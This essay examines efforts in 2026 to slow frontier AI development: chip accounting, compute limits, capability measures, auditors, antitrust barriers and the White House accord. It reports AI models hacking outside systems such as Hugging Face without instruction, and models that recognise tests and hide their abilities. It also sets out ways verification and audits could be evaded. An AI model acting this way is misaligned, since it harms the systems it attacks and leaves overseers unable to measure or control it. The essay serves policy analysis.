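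Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy that recommends investing now in better information about frontier AI in the United States and abroad, because nobody knows which path the technology will take. Qian warns in Thompson's article that neither country is well placed to recognize what the other is building. An American analyst who looked only for giant data centres might miss progress made through robots, and a Chinese analyst who expected slow progress through robots might miss a sudden advance in software.

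## Can each side check that the other has slowed down?

A government that slows down needs to know whether its rival is cheating before the rival gains a lead it can use, but it doesn't need to know immediately or with certainty. In the earlier stag hunt, a side lost 7 by holding back while the other raced, and 5 if both raced. If monitoring sometimes catches cheating early enough for the side holding back to resume racing on level terms, that side loses 5 instead of 7 in those cases. Better monitoring then reduces how much each side must trust the other.

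| Chance of catching a cheat in time | How likely the rival must be to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 17% |

The difficulty is detecting cheating in time. A method with a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret project in any month has a 92 percent chance of exposing it within two years, but only a 47 percent chance within six months. Four such methods together would have a 92 percent chance of exposing it within six months if they were independent, but a government that hides a project well from one will probably hide it from the others too.

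The faster AI progresses, the less time each side has to detect work the other is hiding. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict code they have not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, six months of hidden work would bring about as much improvement as three and a half years at the old one.

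### What each method can see

Some methods of checking, such as satellites and spying, need no permission from the country being watched, while others need its help. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Hidden stocks of computing power | What the chips are doing | Where armed forces and spy agencies keep their chips |
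| Limiting data-centre power | Large new sites | Small sites, better chips and better algorithms | Very little that satellites don't already show |
| Inspecting large training runs | Declared runs that break the rules | Runs on undeclared chips | Training methods, and perhaps the model itself |
| Inspectors inside companies | Unreleased models and internal research | Projects hidden somewhere else | A company's most valuable ideas |
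| Whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small or loyal teams | Whatever the informant knows |
| National intelligence | Construction, purchases and communications | Most details of what computers are calculating | The spies' own sources, if they show their evidence |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, uses nearly all of these methods. It starts with chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power use and inspections. Nobody could keep more computing power together than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, except at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take four years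 to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty allows for training a model.

Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips because the danger depends on how many chips are missing, even if they are a small share of the total. Suppose a country has two million H100s and inspectors account for 99 percent of them. The missing 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about four months.

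A cap on data-centre power would be easier to check. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. It argues that data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because satellites can see them and they give off unmistakable heat. A cap would slow work that needs enormous numbers of chips, such as running millions of AI systems as researchers. It would do less to slow a single training run, because about 26,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months while drawing only about 40 megawatts, including cooling.

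### Checking what the chips do

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and would restrict them to a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³ operations, since a developer could otherwise keep improving today's best models without starting a new one. The treaty would treat any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a violator intended.

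Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a model or just running one. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to its results on practice tasks. While the model is working on those tasks, the chips do much the same work as when it is serving customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can do some of the checking.

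*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. It suggests installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. That centre could analyse secret records and release only the conclusion, so neither side would have to show the other its models.

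Their conclusion is encouraging because they assumed conditions that would make verification hard: developers could spread training across many small sites, algorithms would improve quickly, and armed forces would use AI for secret work. But they still expected detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify. Their timetable is less encouraging, because five years from the report's publication is 2030, two years after Anthropic expects transformative AI. An earlier agreement would have to rely on cruder limits and more human inspectors.

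The treaty's own procedures could also hinder verification. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would approve surprise inspections by consensus. This appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other government would still have to decide alone what it meant.

### Why a fixed limit loses its force

Limits on computation restrict how much can be used to train a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Researchers estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient by comparing the growth in models' abilities with the computation used to train them, as Epoch AI explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency increases about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of threefold.

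The table shows what it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The last two columns give the number of H100s needed to finish in three months at half speed.

| Years from now | Operations, if efficiency rises sixfold a year | H100s, sixfold | H100s, threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 710 | 2,900 |
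| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 | 950 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 20 | 320 |

At the sixfold rate, the run would fall below the level the treaty bans after about two and a half years. After four years it would need only slightly more than the 16 chips that anyone could own without inspection. Accounting for chips would also have to become far more exact. In the country with two million H100s, finding 99.9 percent of them would still leave 2,000 missing. After two years, that would be almost enough for three such runs at once.

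A low limit may last longer than these figures suggest. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers confined to small runs would get little benefit from such a technique and might not notice its value.

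On the other hand, some frontier models already need less computation than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. The treaty's ban threshold is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so the ban would still have stopped many of these runs, but it would need tightening sooner.

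Scher and colleagues propose two remedies. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to keep the lower limits. The treaty would also forbid research into better algorithms, to stop efficiency from rising. They consider this necessary partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models, for example, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

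The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check. About every two weeks, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² operations, the largest that needs no approval. A secret team could test many ideas that way. It would still need far more chips to find out which ideas worked at scale and to use those ideas to build a frontier model.

### Measuring ability instead of computation

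A limit on models' abilities would not weaken as algorithms improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits of this kind, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Developers would not go past a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

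Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one being that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, against GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

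Developers could also cheat easily, by changing training in ways that worsened a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but would then be bad at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

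Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing tests, and a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do. Companies also need to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, so comparing their losses directly would be misleading.

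Measuring models' abilities would show governments when limits on computation needed to change. But inspectors can test only models they know about, so they would still need to search for hidden chips.

### Inspectors and informants

Evaluators inside companies can see much of what Kaplan wants to track, but they may not be able to show it to anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Those conclusions may satisfy people who trust METR, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust it. The jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could help, because both governments would have checked how it produced its conclusions.

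Auditors could instead check how a company divides up its computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors verify it. In their example, research that makes AI more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing without pacing and 20 percent with it. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of the company's total computing, a company that cheated could raise the 20 percent to 26, still far below 66.

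The auditors would need a definition of the research they were limiting. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much as capability research than too little. A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it would also restrict some safety research.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any month. A project with 1,000 staff would have a 63 percent chance of exposure each month, and one with 50 would have a 5 percent chance. Scher and colleagues think the research ban they propose is easier to enforce because few people have the right skills, thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project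 will need fewer people.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China can restrain each other without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as a rapid rise in the research AI does by itself, attempts by AI to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing.

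In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that was certain to be imposed had to be greater than 2 to make holding back the better choice. If the chance of catching a cheat is 50 percent, the penalty must be greater than 4, and if it is 10 percent, greater than 20. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for poor detection, but only if other countries can still impose it, which they could not do if the cheater had already gained a decisive advantage.

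Wagman's pact also depends on information that governments cannot see from outside, such as how much research a rival's AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on this, on how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and on how the company allocates its computing. The pact would need such figures from both countries and a way to check them.

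Aschenbrenner and Anthropic have warned that secret work could defeat an agreement, and Scher and colleagues list secret state projects among the main threats to their treaty. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du conclude that the two governments should cooperate on narrower problems that they can address without slowing down, such as containing cyberattacks by AI agents.

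The sceptics are probably right that nobody can reliably police ideas. Building and running a frontier model is easier to detect, as long as it takes thousands of chips. If a secret project needs 26,000 H100s to gain a usable lead, inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it in time, and Wagman's approach could work. They probably have little chance of finding one that needs only a few hundred. An agreement would be much easier to check if it began while a usable lead still required many chips, and if it slowed the research that reduces that number.

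## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise, made in 2023, to stop developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, even if other developers continued. In June it offered instead to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an offer commits a company to little while nobody can meet its condition. By September the heads of three rival companies had said they agreed with Anthropic, which made the offer easier to test.

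### A summer of delays

The Trump administration imposed the summer's first clear delays in June and July, when it restricted advanced models under few published rules, according to Nolan. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The government can evidently hold back American companies quickly.

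However, a company that delays a release can still build its next model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a longer gap between building a model and releasing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because each firm's progress stays hidden for longer. Delaying releases could therefore protect the public while making the companies less sure of one another's progress.

OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until the company has better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident in July might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The company shut down and encrypted the research prototype involved, and Altman later said the incident had forced a pause in training. OpenAI may have done roughly what it promised, but rivals get little assurance from a promise when the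 company that made it decides whether it applies.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to help build the means to slow down. A week later the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a framework for testing models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge what passing the tests means unless they know what the tests require.

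By 19 August the leading developers seemed to have "sort of paused", as Siegler (2026) put it in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He compared them to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. The lull may have been due to caution after the incident, government pressure, or an ordinary gap between releases.

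### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) describes the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour later Musk, whose company had stayed out of the July statement, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

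The companies also had a political reason to volunteer. Midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favored them.

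Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but named no steps their own companies would take, and none of the four said how much development should slow.

Sacks's challenge was hard to meet because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, and companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law.

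### Why slowing down together may be illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn the plainest cases, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks like an agreement to restrict output, because customers get less than competition would have given them.

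Safety may be a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that the Sherman Act assumes competition is beneficial and that only Congress can decide otherwise.

A company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down. The legal risk comes from making its restraint depend on a rival's, yet players in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance. Telling a rival "We will slow down if you do" may help establish trust while also providing evidence of an agreement.

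On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. They want triple damages and a court order, but they do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

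Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's remark shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's shows they went ahead anyway. But Altman's words could also describe work that a company can do alone, such as letting in outside evaluators. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, who fears that AI will escape human control if private deals between companies govern its safety.

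The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives can share an opinion without making one. The obvious defence is awkward for the companies, though, because to win they may have to argue that they never committed to slowing down together, a position Sacks would welcome. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that by 3 October no judge had allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

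Even a lawsuit that fails can discourage restraint. In the earlier stag hunt, each side had to be about 67 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If holding back together also exposed each side to an expected legal cost of 0.5, it would have to be 80 percent sure. At a cost of 1, a side would gain nothing by holding back even if it were certain that its rival would too. Any higher cost would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

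An antitrust exemption would remove this cost, and senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies wanted a broad exemption, which would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

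In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed an exemption but thought government guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can, for example, write a letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that officials could lawfully balance safety against lost competition.

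Guidance letters would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because customers brought it and the letters do not bind customers. A law that set the same limits for every company would be a better remedy. Companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, and the government could punish violators.

### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he posted the one-page text on his social network. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

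Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four parts as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. None of the four parts limits how fast a company develops AI or how capable its models may become.

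Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. Companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in it. Under the accord, a committee of each company's directors reviews the auditors' reports. This review could help a board that wants to restrain its managers, but rivals would learn little unless the company published the findings.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), and Basu reports that Amodei used the same words. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

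### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies made the most progress on their promise about evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026) called these evaluators "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*.

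One company admitted evaluators first and a rival followed a month later, as people who expect conditional cooperation would predict. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up progress, so this is weak evidence that the same companies would follow each other into a real slowdown. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's report on October, so rivals had to take a good deal on trust.

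### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump objected to the proposed slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. In the week before the White House accord, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump soon played down the idea of doing more with China. "We're leading," he told reporters. "Why would I want to do anything?"

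An incident channel between the US and China would not slow the race, but it would make the race less likely to cause a war. If an American company's AI agents attacked Chinese networks without being instructed to, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack.

After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, according to Thorbecke, and China said only in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

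The table compares the year's main promises.

| Promise | Form | Limit on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A slower pace, 12 September | Executives' essay and posts | Yes, but no amount |
| US–China incident channel, September | Government announcement | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Signed text | None |
| Evaluators, October and November | Company announcements and agreements | None |
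| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's remarks | No details |
| Human role in military decisions, November | Bessent's remarks | None |

The promises with the clearest written terms did not limit speed, and the only one that clearly concerned speed had no terms.

### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI offers the best evidence of restraint. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had also postponed going public. It probably gave something up by making these decisions, so they are more convincing than a post supporting Amodei.

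On the day of Altman's interview, however, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

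By 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6.2, though version numbers are a poor measure of progress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic began selling shares to the public that week at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The September pledges had worried some startups that depend on these models (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*), but investors were still willing to pay for growth.

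AI was also doing more of the companies' research. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Hashim and colleagues write that this evidence and a more alarming report about Anthropic had convinced some people in AI safety that it was too late for policy to help.

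None of this rules out some voluntary slowing. Suppose better tools made each hour of research twice as productive, and a company responded by halving the hours it spent making AI more capable. Its models would improve as fast as before, so outsiders would see no slowdown, even though progress would have been twice as fast without the cut. A company could also cancel a training run it expected to fail and call this pacing.

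To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how each company divided its computing power between safety and capability research, which training runs it had cancelled and why, and how long finished models waited before release. Evaluators might learn some of this, but they could not know for certain what each company would have done if nobody had called for a slowdown.

On 24 November, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki was proposing a measure on which to base a coordinated slowdown. The companies were still discussing what to measure, so they probably had no working common limit. The public evidence shows delays to particular models, but no general slowdown after September.

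### The charge against Anthropic

On 18 November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause even if others did not. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

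The complaint describes Anthropic's conduct fairly, but that conduct is also consistent with wanting a joint slowdown. A company that would slow down only if others did will keep racing until they do. Anthropic has done some things that would make it easier for others to join a slowdown, such as letting METR in and calling for a binding law. It has also raised a lot of money from investors who expect it to grow, which will make slowing down more expensive.

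The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. The two groups presumably want Anthropic to change in opposite directions, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for a particular policy.

### Which predictions held up

People who want the United States to stay ahead were right that it would be hard to turn promises of restraint into limits. But Aschenbrenner also expected a large lead to give its holder time to work on safety. Trump believed the United States had such a lead and cited it as a reason not to cooperate with China. If other leaders think the same way, a lead will provide much less safety than Aschenbrenner hoped.

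Advocates of an agreement can point to how quickly the chief executives endorsed a slower pace once one of them proposed it. They may have kept quiet until then partly because they feared that others would not follow. But their later conduct supports Karpf's criticism. They did more to provide information than to limit themselves, and no authority could punish a company that continued as before.

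Tan predicted that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause its training temporarily and helped start the public debate, so the prediction was too strong in the short run. By November, though, the companies were releasing new models again and AI was doing more of their research. One minor incident is weak evidence of how they would respond to a disaster that killed people.

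Events in 2026 were a poor test of whether the threat of sabotage deters countries from racing to build superintelligence. The incident channel resembles the communication that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, but it does not establish how close to superintelligence either country can get before the other attacks.

Events in 2026 best supported one claim made by critics of "arms race" language, that much of the race is between American companies and that Washington could slow it. The main obstacles to a domestic slowdown that year were competition between American companies, the risk of antitrust suits and a president who opposed limits. The summer's export controls showed that the companies would comply when the government insisted. Fear of China still mattered, because Trump and Sacks both used it to argue against slowing down.

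By late November some legislators were trying to write the missing rules. California proposals would allow emergency shutdowns and place independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to Hashim and colleagues. In Congress, a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum national standards and treat AI that improves itself as a separate source of catastrophic risk.
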